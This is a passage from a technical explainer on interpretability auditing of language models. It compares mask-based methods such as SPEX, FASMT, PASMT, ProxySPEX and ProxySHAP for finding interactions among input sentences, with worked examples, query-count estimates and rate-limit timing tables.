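| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
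| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | – |

SPEX always beat the single-feature methods, but on short inputs Faith-Banzhaf was about as good and sometimes better. SPEX's main advantage over Faith-Banzhaf is that the auditor needs less computing time, because SPEX doesn't have to list every possible interaction. Kang and colleagues note that when n and d are small enough, an auditor can skip the decoding and fit all the candidate parity terms with a lasso regression.

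The HotpotQA questions with 64 to 127 sentences are closest to the running example. On these questions, SPEX explained 63 percent of the variation, compared with 53 percent for the best single-feature method. A model with one score per sentence has only about 100 coefficients to estimate, so it would probably have reached 53 percent with far fewer queries. SPEX found an average of 73 coefficients on these inputs, well below the 351 that the running example allows for.

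Kang and colleagues also ran SPEX with b = 4 and b = 6. With b = 4, it needs a sixteenth of the queries, and it still often beat the single-feature methods and those limited to pairs. An auditor with a small query budget could start with b = 4 and increase it if the predictions on new masks are poor.

### Removing features and recovering labelled sentences

R² measures how accurately a method predicts the output for documents with half their sentences missing, but an auditor usually cares most about the complete document. Kang and colleagues therefore also used each method to choose the r features whose removal should change the output most, removed them, and measured the change relative to the original output. SPEX chose better features than every other method on HotpotQA and DROP inputs with 32 to 63 features. On film reviews of that length, it was about as good as the methods that score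 pairs. On longer inputs, it beat the single-feature methods.

HotpotQA also includes human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions from each method and averaged the share of labelled sentences in each, so an interaction of three sentences scores 2/3 if two are labelled. SPEX scored higher than Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap with interactions of up to three sentences, for every number of masks tested. It came close to its best score with relatively few masks. In an example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences.

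This test gives full marks for finding a single labelled sentence, so a method can score well without finding the sentences' joint effect. The labels also mark the sentences a person needs to answer the question, but a model may use other sentences or may have learned the answer in training. Agreement with the labels makes an explanation more plausible, but an auditor who suspects that a model is using the wrong evidence should expect the explanation to disagree with them.

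### Two models with the same wrong answer

Kang and colleagues also gave the altered trolley problem to Llama 3.2 3B-Instruct, which answered correctly only 11.8 percent of the time, about as rarely as GPT-4o mini. Instead of the four-word interaction behind GPT-4o mini's mistake, SPEX found a strong interaction among the words "you haven't yet", from a closing remark that pulling the lever might strain someone who hasn't stretched. Many other words in that sentence also pushed Llama towards the wrong answer. SPEX found another harmful interaction between "trolley" and the puzzle's first word, "A".

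The remark about stretching is another reason not to pull the lever, so it should have helped the model. SHAP gave negative scores to "pulling" and "lever" but positive scores to the words around them. When Kang and colleagues deleted the whole sentence, Llama's accuracy rose to 20.8 percent. This only partly supports the SPEX explanation, because Llama still got the puzzle wrong most of the time.

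## Choosing each mask from earlier answers

SPEX fixes all 31,488 of its masks before the auditor gets any answers, so it can't concentrate on the parts of the document that turn out to matter. Two algorithms from Erginbas and colleagues instead use earlier answers to choose later masks. Both search for AND terms and need numerical answers. The Fully-Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transform (FASMT) chooses each mask using all the earlier answers, while the Partially-Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transform (PASMT) sends its masks in rounds.

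Both algorithms sort the possible interactions into *bins* and calculate the sum of the Möbius coefficients in each bin. At first, a single bin contains every possible interaction, and its sum is the model's answer on the complete document. The auditor splits a bin by hiding a group of sentences. One new bin gets the interactions that contain none of the hidden sentences, and the other gets those that contain at least one. If a bin's sum is zero, the auditor assumes that all its coefficients are zero and drops it. The splitting continues until each remaining bin contains only one possible interaction.

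After the first split, a single answer may mix several bins. Suppose the auditor hides sentences 1 and 2 to split the bin of interactions that involve any of sentences 1–4. The answer also includes every interaction that involves none of those four sentences, because the mask keeps those too. FASMT therefore finishes the bin without sentences 1–4 first, so that the auditor knows its interactions and can subtract them from later answers.

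### Two interactions among eight features

Suppose an input has eight features and f = 5·x₃·x₆ + 2·x₇, where each x is 1 if the mask keeps that feature and 0 if it hides it. The auditor knows only that no interaction has more than d = 2 features. FASMT chooses its groups with Hwang's binary splitting. The version used here starts with d equal groups, so the auditor begins with features 1–4 and 5–8.

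| Query | Hidden | Answer | Minus known interactions | New bins and their sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 7 | 7 | all interactions: 7 |
| 2 | 1–4 | 2 | 2 | none of 1–4: 2; some of 1–4: 7 − 2 = 5 |
| 3 | 1–8 | 0 | 0 | empty set: 0; only features from 5–8: 2 |
| 4 | 1–6 | 2 | 2 | only 7 or 8 or both: 2; some of 5–6: 0 |
| 5 | 1–7 | 0 | 0 | 8 alone: 0; 7, perhaps with 8: 2 |
| 6 | 1–6, 8 | 2 | 2 | **7 alone: 2**; 7 with 8: 0 |
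| 7 | 1, 2 | 7 | 7 − 2 = 5 | 3 or 4 but not 1 or 2: 5; 1 or 2: 0 |
| 8 | 1–3 | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 4 but not 3: 0; 3, perhaps with another: 5 |
| 9 | 1, 2, 4 | 7 | 7 − 2 = 5 | 3 without 4: 5; 3 with 4: 0 |
| 10 | all but 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 alone: 0; 3 with one of 5–8: 5 |
| 11 | 1, 2, 4–6 | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 3 with 7 or 8: 0; 3 with 5 or 6: 5 |
| 12 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 7 | 7 − 2 = 5 | **3 with 6: 5**; 3 with 5: 0 |

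The auditor uses queries 3–6 to search the bin without features 1–4 and finds that feature 7 has weight 2. They then return to the other bin, subtracting 2 from each answer whose mask keeps feature 7. Twelve queries are enough to find both interactions, although there are 37 candidate sets of up to two features.

FASMT handles nested interactions, which the fixed design of the Sparse Möbius Transform often fails to separate. If the two interactions were {3} and {3, 6}, with weights 2 and 5, FASMT would find them with eight queries.

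The result depends on the limit on degree. If {3, 6, 7} also had weight 4, the auditor would stop looking for more members of the set after finding features 3 and 6, and would report {3, 6} with weight 9.

### The number of queries

FASMT makes one query per split. Each interaction is in only one bin at a time, so at most s bins with non-zero sums exist at any depth. Binary splitting isolates a set of up to d features among n after on the order of d log(n/d) splits. As Erginbas and colleagues show, the total is therefore on the order of

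$$s\cdot d\log_2\frac{n}{d}.$$

For the running example, this is 50 × 3 × log₂(33.3), or about 759 queries with constant factors dropped, compared with the lower bound of 62. Identifying one function also takes 759 bits, so FASMT gains roughly one bit per query, out of a possible 12.3.

The omitted constants are small. With three starting groups of 33 or 34 sentences, isolating a triple takes at most 23 splits. The first six depths can have at most 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 bins, and each of the other 17 can have at most 50. Including the query on the complete document, the total is at most 914 queries, about 1/34 of what SPEX uses.

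Much of this efficiency comes from splitting on groups of sentences. *Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases* (Wendler, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier algorithm, SSFT, which also splits sums and drops the empty ones but adds only one feature at each step. It needs at most nk − k log₂ k + k queries for k coefficients, or about 4,768 for the running example. Unlike FASMT, it doesn't need a limit on interaction size.

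### Splitting every bin in the same round

FASMT has to finish one bin before starting the next, so its queries run one after another. PASMT uses the same sequence of hidden groups for every bin, so the auditor can split all the bins at once.

In the eight-feature example, suppose the auditor has already split on features 1–4, giving two bins with sums 2 and 5, and the next group is {1, 2, 5, 6}. The auditor sends two masks together. The first hides features 1–6 and returns 2, the sum of the interactions in the first bin that avoid the new group. The second hides only {1, 2, 5, 6} and also returns 2, but this answer covers the interactions in both bins that avoid the group. Subtracting the first answer from the second leaves 0 for the second bin. The first bin's sum of 2 therefore comes from interactions that avoid the group, and the second bin's sum of 5 comes from interactions that involve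 it. With more bins, the auditor finds all the sums by the same kind of subtraction, starting with the bins whose masks hide the most features.

The groups come from a disjunct matrix, the design that guarantees a correct result in non-adaptive group testing. It ensures that any two sets of up to d sentences differ in at least one split. Such a matrix needs on the order of d² log n groups, so PASMT takes that many rounds, with at most s queries in each:

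$$O(d^2\log n)\ \text{rounds},\qquad O(sd^2\log n)\ \text{queries}.$$

For the running example, this gives about 60 rounds and 3,000 queries, with constants dropped. The number of rounds doesn't depend on s, so a document with 500 interactions would need more queries per round but no more rounds.

A design made for 100 sentences does better than the formula suggests. The auditor can arrange the sentences in a 10 × 10 grid and use the ten rows and ten columns as groups. A pair of orthogonal Latin squares adds 20 more groups, and no two sentences share more than one of the 40 groups. Each sentence belongs to four groups, and any three other sentences together can appear in at most three of those four, so the matrix is disjunct for d = 3. PASMT then needs 40 rounds and at most 1,764 queries.

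The auditor can reduce the number of rounds further by applying several groups at once. With four groups per round, each bin splits into 16 and needs 15 new queries, so the audit takes ten rounds and at most 6,256 queries.

Erginbas and colleagues also describe a hybrid that first runs PASMT with a weaker matrix, which needs only on the order of d log n groups. This narrows each interaction down to a short list of candidate sentences, and FASMT then searches within the lists. The hybrid needs on the order of sd log n queries and d log n + sd rounds, or about 1,000 queries in 170 rounds for the running example, again with constants dropped.

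In principle, these extra rounds are unnecessary, because the fixed designs of Bshouty and Mazzawi use only one. However, Bshouty and Mazzawi proved only that such designs exist, and the constant factor in the number of queries grows exponentially with d, as *Learning Partitions using Rank Queries* (2024) points out. Whether one round is enough also depends on what the queries return. *Optimal Graph Reconstruction by Counting Connected Components in Induced Subgraphs* (2025) studies queries that return the number of separate pieces in part of a network, instead of the number of links. With such queries, any single-round method needs on the order of n² of them even when the network has only about n links, while two rounds come within a factor of log² n of the adaptive minimum.

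### When rounds matter more than queries

The auditor pays per query, but how long the audit takes depends on the number of rounds, how quickly the model responds, and how many requests the provider accepts at once. The table assumes two seconds per response and about 2,500 tokens per query. Its last column applies a limit of one million tokens per minute, which allows 400 queries per minute.

| Method | Queries | Rounds | Time without a limit | Time at 400 queries a minute |
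|---|---|---|---|---|
| FASMT | up to 914 | up to 914 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| PASMT, one group per round | up to 1,764 | 40 | 80 seconds | about 5 minutes |
| PASMT, four groups per round | up to 6,256 | 10 | 20 seconds | about 16 minutes |
| SPEX, b = 8 | 31,488 | 1 | 2 seconds | 79 minutes |

Fewer rounds always save time when there is no limit. With the limit, SPEX becomes the slowest method, and PASMT with one group per round is the fastest.

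OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists one million tokens per minute for the lowest paid tier of its Astra, Sol and Terra models. The same tier allows 5,000 requests per minute, so an audit of a long document reaches the token limit first. The highest standard tier allows 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens per minute, enough for all the SPEX queries in just over two minutes. But OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens per minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50 percent every 15 minutes. An auditor who starts at that level and follows this advice would need about 47 minutes for the same queries. Large rounds can also hit a rate limit while below the stated number of requests per minute, because a limit of 60 per minute may be enforced as one per second, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*.

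Response times also vary. In tests of older models, AIMultiple measured a wait for the first token of 0.5 seconds from GPT-5.2 on business analysis and 7.5 seconds from DeepSeek V3.2 on translation. Audit queries need little or no generated text, so this wait would make up most of the response time. FASMT's 914 queries would take about eight minutes at the shorter wait and nearly two hours at the longer one.

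Batch services, which process many requests in the background, suit fixed designs best. Anthropic warns that requests in a batch can expire after 24 hours. If every batch took a full day, PASMT's 40 rounds would take 40 days. SPEX could send all its masks in one batch, if the service accepts that many.

The number of rounds matters much less when an auditor has many documents. The auditor can run a separate FASMT search on each of 1,000 documents at the same time, so the total number of queries determines the cost and, under a rate limit, the time. FASMT is then the best of the four, if the answers are accurate enough for it to work.

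### Effects that cancel

Both algorithms rely on the assumption that a bin with a sum of zero is empty. A small function shows what happens when it isn't:

$$f=x_1x_2-x_3.$$

Sentences 1 and 2 together raise the output by 1, and sentence 3 lowers it by 1. These effects cancel on the complete document, so the first query returns 0. FASMT drops the only bin and stops without finding any interactions. PASMT fails in the same way. Yet hiding sentence 3 would raise the output to 1, and hiding sentence 1 would lower it to −1.

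To rule this out, Erginbas and colleagues assume that no group of non-zero coefficients adds up to zero. Their proofs use this only for groups that can end up in the same bin. The assumption holds if every coefficient is positive, and it holds with probability 1 if the coefficients are drawn at random from a continuous range.

Real documents can produce cancellations without any coincidence. Suppose sentences 1 and 2 state the same fact, and the model answers correctly if it can read either. This rule is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ as a sum of AND terms. Hiding sentence 1 leaves the output at 1, so the interactions that involve sentence 1 sum to 1 − 1 = 0, and FASMT drops their bin. The search then finds sentence 2 with weight 1 and reports that sentence 1 has no effect. This plausible but wrong answer is worse than an empty result. With ten copies of the fact, FASMT would report only one.

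Wendler and colleagues encountered the same problem with SSFT. In one example, a customer chooses among a tablet, a laptop and a tablet pen. An empty basket is worth nothing, so the first query returns zero and the algorithm would drop every interaction. They avoid this by starting the search one step later. They also prove that SSFT fails only on a set of functions with measure zero, so randomly chosen coefficients would almost never produce one. But the set includes some important functions, such as the number of links cut when a network is divided in two.

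Their remedy, called SSFT+, gives each interaction a random multiplier so that effects of equal size no longer cancel. Applied to AND terms, it replaces f(S) with

$$g(S)=f(S)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,f(S\setminus\{i\}),$$

where the c's are random numbers. This multiplies M(T) by 1 plus the sum of the c's for features outside T. For x₁x₂ − x₃, take c₁ = 0.3, c₂ = −1.1 and c₃ = 0.8. The complete document and the three versions with one sentence hidden return 0, −1, −1 and 1. Then g = 0 − 0.3 + 1.1 + 0.8 = 1.6, so the search continues. Once it has isolated an interaction, the auditor divides by the known multiplier to get the true weight.

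This takes many queries because each value of g can require up to n + 1. For 100 sentences, FASMT's 914 queries could become about 92,000, nearly three times as many as SPEX needs. Wendler and colleagues counted the queries for simulated bidders in an auction of 98 goods. For bidders with local interests, SSFT used about 3,000 queries on average and had a relative error of 0.57, while SSFT+ used 229,000 and recovered the function exactly. For national bidders, whose preferences were not sparse, SSFT+ used 3.3 million queries, compared with 71,000 for SSFT, and was no more accurate.

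Cancellation hinders these searches, but the interactions can still be identified. Bshouty and Mazzawi's result holds for any real weights. If two different functions each have at most s interactions, their difference has at most 2s, so it is enough to find a set of masks on which every such difference is non-zero at least once. For triples, they prove that the joint effect of three random, non-overlapping groups of sentences is non-zero with probability at least 1/64, whatever the weights. Enough random groups will therefore expose any difference. One open question that Erginbas and colleagues list is whether an efficient algorithm can do without the assumption.

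### Sums that are nearly zero

With a real model, no bin sums to exactly zero, because random variation changes the answers, and even a model with repeatable answers has the long tail of weak interactions that Qin and colleagues observed. An auditor who dropped only bins that summed to zero would keep splitting until each of the 166,751 candidates had its own bin.

The auditor must therefore choose a threshold below which a sum counts as zero. Wendler and colleagues used 0.001 for SSFT, and also kept at most 1,000 sets at each step. Their answers came from exact calculations, so a low threshold was enough. Noisy answers require a higher threshold, which makes near-cancellations more common. If a bin contains two interactions with independent weights spread evenly between −5 and 5, their sum has about a 10 percent chance of being within 0.5 of zero. With a threshold of 0.5, the auditor would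 drop both interactions in those cases, even if each weight were 4 or more in size.

Errors also build up during the search. In the eight-feature example, query 11 returned 2, and the auditor subtracted the weight of feature 7, which came from query 6. If each answer has a typical error of 0.5, the difference has a typical error of about 0.7. FASMT must also keep an interaction at every split until it is alone in its bin. With 23 splits and a 1 percent chance of wrongly dropping an interaction at each, FASMT would lose about a fifth of them. SPEX is less vulnerable, because an interaction it can't separate in one grouping may be recoverable from another.

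Missingness bias is another difficulty. To establish that a sentence acts alone, FASMT has to hide all 99 others, as query 6 did on a smaller scale. A language model may therefore behave least normally on the queries that determine which sentences belong to an interaction.

Erginbas and colleagues leave noise as an open problem. They suggest borrowing from group testing methods that tolerate wrong answers, and consider PASMT the more promising starting point because its groups are fixed in advance.

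### Tests on circuits and metabolic networks

Erginbas and colleagues tested FASMT on 18 networks from engineering and biology. Nine are digital circuits, in which each interaction is a wire and its features are the logic gates it connects. The circuits have 243 to 3,719 features and 211 to 3,611 interactions of up to 17 features each. The other nine are metabolic networks, in which each interaction is a chemical reaction and its features are the compounds involved. These have fewer interactions, 29 to 73, but the largest involves 331 compounds. Erginbas and colleagues left out reactions that involved a fifth or more of a network's compounds.

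A query on one of these networks returns the number of wires or reactions whose features are all present. For the largest metabolic network, with 1,877 compounds and 38 reactions, the formula for FASMT gives about 31,500 queries. A method based on parity terms would be infeasible there, because a single reaction among 331 compounds has 2³³¹ parity coefficients. The circuits and metabolic networks have overlapping interactions, so the results are evidence that FASMT doesn't need the random placement that the Sparse Möbius Transform assumes. On randomly generated networks, the query counts of both FASMT and PASMT grew with n, s and d as the theory predicts.

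These experiments don't test the conditions a language model auditor would face. The answers were exact, and every interaction had a positive weight (1 in the circuits and metabolic networks, between 1 and 2 in the random ones), so interactions couldn't cancel each other out. The experiments didn't include a language model or any other neural network, and as of early December 2026 there appears to be no published test of FASMT or PASMT on one. An auditor could first try FASMT on a language model with a ten-sentence document, where 1,024 queries give every coefficient and show which interactions the search missed.

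## Random masks and fitted proxy models

FASMT and PASMT need several rounds because their later masks depend on earlier answers. The auditor can instead keep or hide each sentence at random, send all the masks in one round, and fit a simple *proxy model* to the answers. The auditor then looks for interactions in the proxy, which takes no further queries.

The lasso regression from the pilot is one such proxy. The auditor lists a collection 𝒞 of candidate sets, such as all sets of up to three sentences, and chooses the Fourier coefficients that minimize

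$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(f(S_i)-\sum_{T\in\mathcal C}\sigma(S_i,T)\,F(T)\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{T\in\mathcal C}|F(T)|,$$

where S₁ to S_m are the masks. The first part is the prediction error, and the second is the lasso's penalty on the size of the coefficients. A larger λ leaves fewer terms, and the auditor picks the λ that best predicts masks left out of the fit.

### Why a few thousand masks can be enough

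With 166,751 candidates and a few thousand answers, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly. *Compressed sensing*, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, explains why the lasso can still find the right set. If a mask keeps each sentence with probability one half, any two different parity terms have the same sign half the time, so they are uncorrelated. In a sample of m masks, their correlation is typically about 1/√m in size, so a combination of a few terms can't easily approximate a different one.

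The auditor could also estimate each coefficient separately, by multiplying each answer by the sign of the parity term and averaging. If 350 terms of equal size produce all the variation in the output, each coefficient is about 0.053 standard deviations of the output. With m masks, each average has a typical error of 1/√m standard deviations, and the largest of 166,751 such errors is about five times that. Telling the real terms from the spurious ones would take about 36,000 masks, even with exact answers, because the other 349 terms add noise to each average.

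The lasso needs fewer masks because it fits all the terms together, so the terms it accounts for don't add noise to its estimates of the others. For k non-zero coefficients among N candidates, compressed sensing needs on the order of k log(N/k) masks, or about 2,200 here with constants dropped. Proven guarantees can require many more masks. *Sparse Polynomial Learning and Graph Sketching* (2014) proves that a similar optimization program succeeds with 4,096·n·s² random masks, or about 50 billion here.

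The number of candidates is a more practical obstacle, because it grows roughly as n^d. With 5,315 masks, the table of signs has about 890 million entries for all sets of up to three sentences, which fits in an ordinary computer's memory, but about 420 billion for sets of up to five. Researchers therefore often run the lasso on single features only, which takes 100 columns in the running example but can't find any interactions.

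### Why random masks suit AND terms badly

An auditor might prefer to fit AND terms, since each interaction would then need one coefficient instead of up to eight. Erginbas and colleagues show why standard compressed sensing doesn't work well with AND terms. The terms for {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3} differ only on masks that keep sentences 1 and 2 and hide sentence 3. If a mask keeps each sentence with probability p, the expected overlap between the two terms is √p, where 1 means identical. At p = ½ the overlap is 0.71, but a standard guarantee for sparse recovery requires it to be below about 0.41. To meet that requirement, the auditor would have to keep each sentence with a probability of at most about 17 percent.

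But masks that keep so few sentences rarely distinguish the two terms. For a set of d sentences and a subset with one sentence fewer, a mask distinguishes the two with probability p^(d−1)(1 − p). At p = 0.17, that is about one mask in 41 for d = 3 and one in 9.4 million for d = 10. Raising p makes the difference easier to observe but also makes the terms more alike.

This conflict rules out the standard guarantees, but not every method that uses random masks. The auditor can keep half the sentences, fit parity terms, and convert the result to AND terms afterwards. This is reasonable for interactions of three sentences, but for an interaction of ten, the auditor would have to find 1,024 parity terms.

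### A guarantee that grows with log n

Eskenazis and Ivanisvili (2021), in *Learning Low-Degree Functions from a Logarithmic Number of Random Queries*, proved that the length of the document need hardly matter. Suppose f always lies between −1 and 1 and has degree at most d. To bring the average squared error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to use

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{e^8d^2}{\varepsilon^{d+1}}\,B_d^{2d}\,\ln\frac{n}{\delta}$$

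random masks, where B_d depends only on d.

Their algorithm averages the answers to estimate every coefficient of up to d features, then sets the small estimates to zero. The older Low-Degree Algorithm of Linial, Mansour and Nisan keeps every estimate. With N masks, each estimate can have an average squared error of about 1/N. In the running example, these errors can add up to about 166,751/N, so the auditor needs more than 1.6 million masks to bring the total below 0.1.

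To show that dropping the small estimates is safe, Eskenazis and Ivanisvili use the Bohnenblust–Hille inequality, which *Three lectures on Fourier analysis and learning theory* (2024) describes as the only new ingredient:

$$\Big(\sum_T|F(T)|^{\frac{2d}{d+1}}\Big)^{\frac{d+1}{2d}}\ \le\ B_d\max_S|f(S)|.$$

It limits both the number of large coefficients and the combined effect of the small ones, however many features there are. If B₃ were 1, for example, a function of degree 3 could have at most 31 coefficients of size 0.1 or more. The algorithm saves queries but not computation, because it still estimates all 166,751 coefficients.

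The table shows how many queries the guarantees require for d = 3, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The second row uses a slightly sharper formula from the proof and sets B₃ to 1, its smallest possible value. The third row comes from *Low-Degree Learning and the Metric Entropy of Polynomials* (Eskenazis, Ivanisvili and Streck, 2023), which also proves a bound for functions with few important parity terms.

| Method | 100 sentences | 1,000 sentences |
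|---|---|---|
| Low-Degree Algorithm | 350 million | 490 billion |
| Eskenazis and Ivanisvili | 190 million | 270 million |
| Eskenazis and colleagues, at most 351 terms | 990,000 | 1.4 million |
| testing every set of up to three sentences | 166,751 | 166,667,501 |

The query count in the second row grows by less than half when there are ten times as many sentences. But the constant is so large that, if answers are exact, testing every set takes fewer queries even for 1,000 sentences. The query count also scales as 1/ε^(d+1), where ε is the error, so reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 requires 10,000 times as many queries when d = 3.

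These are upper bounds, and the true requirement may be far lower. Eskenazis and colleagues prove a lower bound of only 16 queries for 100 sentences, and they don't know whether the factor 1/ε^(d+1) is necessary. Two papers from September 2026 improve the dependence on d. *Polynomial growth of Bohnenblust–Hille constants on the Hamming cube* (2026) proves that B_d grows at most polynomially, and *An $m^{2.943}$ Bohnenblust–Hille Bound on the Boolean Cube* (Slote, Tseng and Volberg, 2026) proves that it grows no faster than about d^2.943. This brings the growth with d in the formula above close to the lower bound's 2^d, but it doesn't change the factor 1/ε^(d+1), which accounts for most of the 190 million.

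An average squared error of 0.1 can also be a poor result. *Tight $L_\infty$ Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials* (van Doornmalen, Molina and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, applied here to 100 sentences. Each sentence adds 0.01 to the output when the mask keeps it and subtracts 0.01 when the mask hides it. An approximation with every sign reversed has an average squared error of 0.04, well within the guarantee, yet it predicts the highest output for the mask that gives the lowest. Always guessing the average would do better, with an error of 0.01. To guarantee an R² of 0.9 for this function, the auditor would need ε = 0.001.

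Van Doornmalen and colleagues prove that if the auditor wants a small error on every mask and knows only that the degree is at most 3, any method needs at least half as many queries as there are candidate sets, or about 83,000. Eskenazis and colleagues show that recovering the function exactly takes one query per candidate set, or 166,751, so enumeration is optimal unless the auditor can also assume sparsity.

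### ProxySPEX step by step

ProxySPEX uses far fewer masks than these theorems require, but it has no comparable guarantee. It fits decision trees and reads the interactions from them, without listing the candidate sets in advance.

The auditor first sends random masks that keep each feature with probability one half, then fits *gradient-boosted trees* to the model's outputs. Each tree uses a series of questions, such as whether the mask keeps sentence 12, to sort masks into leaves that each hold a number. Each new tree corrects the errors left by the previous ones, and the prediction is the sum of all the trees' numbers. Butler and colleagues try 500, 1,000 and 5,000 trees, with a maximum depth of three, five or no limit, and choose the settings by cross-validation.

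The third step converts the trees into Fourier coefficients, working from the leaves towards the root. A leaf with value v has one coefficient, v, for the empty set. Where a tree splits on feature i, let L(T) be the coefficients of the branch in which the feature is hidden, and R(T) those of the branch in which it is kept. The combined coefficients are

$$F(T)=\frac{L(T)+R(T)}{2},\qquad F(T\cup\{i\})=\frac{L(T)-R(T)}{2}.$$

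For example, suppose a tree predicts 0 if sentence 1 is hidden, 4 if sentence 1 is kept and sentence 2 is hidden, and 12 if both are kept. The split on sentence 2 gives coefficients of (4 + 12)/2 = 8 for the empty set and (4 − 12)/2 = −4 for {2}. Combining these with the 0 from the other branch gives 4 for the empty set, −4 for {1}, −2 for {2} and 2 for {1, 2}. When both sentences are kept, the terms for {1} and {2} change sign, so the sum is 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 12, which matches the tree's prediction.

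A tree of depth D can have up to about 4^D coefficients, so 1,000 trees of depth five can produce a million. ProxySPEX adds up the coefficients from all the trees and keeps only the largest. The auditor can then regress the original answers on the remaining terms and use the new coefficients if they give a lower cross-validation error.

### What the trees find and what they miss

Boosted trees suit hierarchical functions because each split has to reduce the prediction error immediately. Suppose three sentences add 8 to the output only when all three are present. Their average contribution is 2 among random masks that keep the first sentence and 0 among masks that remove it, so a tree can improve its predictions by splitting on that sentence. It can then split on the second and third sentences in the branch where the first is kept.

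A parity of five sentences gives the trees no such starting point. Splitting on four or fewer of the sentences leaves the average output the same in every branch. Only the fifth split improves the prediction, so the fitting procedure has no basis for choosing the first four. This explains why the trees did badly in the simulation with ten random parities of five features. In a second simulation, Butler and colleagues gave every subset of each of the ten feature sets its own random coefficient. Boosted trees then predicted the function much better than the lasso, random forests or neural networks did. Random forests average trees that each try to predict the whole output, and they are poor at separating a sum of several effects.

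### How many queries ProxySPEX needs

Butler and colleagues ran ProxySPEX with α·n·log₂ n masks per input, with α = 2, 4, 6 or 8. For an input of 100 sentences, that is 1,329, 2,658, 3,986 or 5,315 queries. SPEX needs 31,488 at b = 8, about 6 to 24 times as many. At 400 queries a minute, ProxySPEX would take about 3 to 13 minutes.

The formula is a rule of thumb borrowed from compressed sensing. Butler and colleagues assume that the number of important coefficients grows in proportion to n, and that the number of candidates adds a factor of d log n. The running example doesn't fit the first assumption well, since its 351 parity terms are 3.5 times the number of sentences. Multiplying 351 by 3 log₂ 100 gives about 7,000 masks, or α = 10.5. The theory omits constant factors, so 5,315 masks might still be enough, but an auditor who expects 50 separate triples should plan for the top of the range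 or beyond.

The tests covered four tasks:

| Task | Inputs | Features per input | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 20 | 256–512 words | DistilBERT |
| HotpotQA | 50 | 64–128 sentences | Llama |
| DROP | 50 | 256–512 words | Llama |
| Captioned images | 50 | 60–85 image patches and words | CLIP |

On average across these tasks, ProxySPEX had an R² about 15 to 25 percent higher than a lasso on single features. As the number of masks grew, ProxySPEX kept improving after the lasso had stopped. SPEX was competitive with the lasso only with the larger numbers of masks. When Butler and colleagues removed the features that each method rated most influential, using 8n log₂ n masks, ProxySPEX again identified influential features better than the lasso. SPEX beat the lasso only on film reviews, because it had too few masks on the other tasks.

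The often-quoted tenfold saving over SPEX comes from the film reviews and captioned images, where ProxySPEX reached the same R² with about a tenth of the queries. The figure is less certain for language models that generate answers. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, points out that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets. The saving in time was smaller than the saving in queries, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. An auditor who pays for each call to a large model would care more about the saving in queries.

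Random masks have two other practical advantages over the structured masks of SPEX. The auditor can stop after any number of queries or add more later, whereas SPEX needs complete groupings. The auditor can also reuse the masks, including the 150 random ones from the pilot. In one case study, Butler and colleagues looked for interactions among the 50,000 training images of an image classifier, where each "query" means training a new classifier on half the images. They used 300,000 results that other researchers had collected for a different method. This corresponds to an α of only about 0.38, but the strongest interactions still included groups of near-duplicate images whose effects overlapped. They present these as examples and had no complete list of true interactions to compare them with.

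### ProxySHAP and exact scores from trees

Some auditors need a standard score for each interaction, such as the Shapley interaction score. For a pair of features, this averages the pair's joint effect over different selections of the other features. In terms of Möbius coefficients, the score for a set S is

$$\sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{M(T)}{|T|-|S|+1}.$$

If three sentences together add 8 to the output and there are no other interactions, each pair among them scores 4.

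*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ways of estimating such scores. SHAP-IQ calculates each score as a weighted average of all the answers. It is fast but inaccurate, because its variance grows with the square of the output's size. KernelSHAP-IQ fits a regression with one coefficient for every candidate set. It is accurate with enough queries, but 100 sentences require 5,051 coefficients for sets of up to two sentences and 166,751 for sets of up to three. ProxySPEX is accurate with few queries, but it returns the interactions of the fitted trees, which may differ from the audited model's. Converting deep trees into Fourier coefficients is also slow.

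Thies and colleagues' own method, ProxySHAP, also fits boosted trees but calculates the scores directly from the leaves. In the tree with two sentences, the leaf for keeping sentence 1 and hiding sentence 2 contributes 4x₁(1 − x₂) = 4x₁ − 4x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the two bits. The leaf for keeping both sentences contributes 12x₁x₂. The sum is 4x₁ + 8x₁x₂, so the Möbius coefficients are 4 for {1} and 8 for {1, 2}.

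Thies and colleagues derive a formula that directly gives each leaf's contribution to any score of this type. Computing a set's score then takes one pass over the leaves, and the time no longer grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. A set has a non-zero score only if all its features appear on the same path from the root to a leaf, so the calculation can skip most sets.

ProxySHAP also draws its masks differently, first choosing how many features to keep, with every number from 0 to n equally likely, and then choosing which ones. A mask drawn this way has a 1/11 chance of keeping all of ten particular sentences and the same chance of hiding all ten. Each chance would be 1/1,024 if the mask kept each sentence with probability one half. The proxy is therefore much more likely to detect an effect that needs ten sentences, or a fact that ten sentences repeat. But many of the masks hide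 nearly everything, and missingness bias is worst for those.

### When to correct the proxy

The fitted trees f̂ never match the audited model f exactly, so their scores are slightly wrong even though the calculation is exact. Because the scores are additive, the score of f equals the score of f̂ plus the score of the residual f − f̂. ProxySHAP can estimate the residual's score from the same answers, using the weighted average from SHAP-IQ, and add it to the trees' score. The corrected score would be exact if the auditor had tried all 2^n masks.

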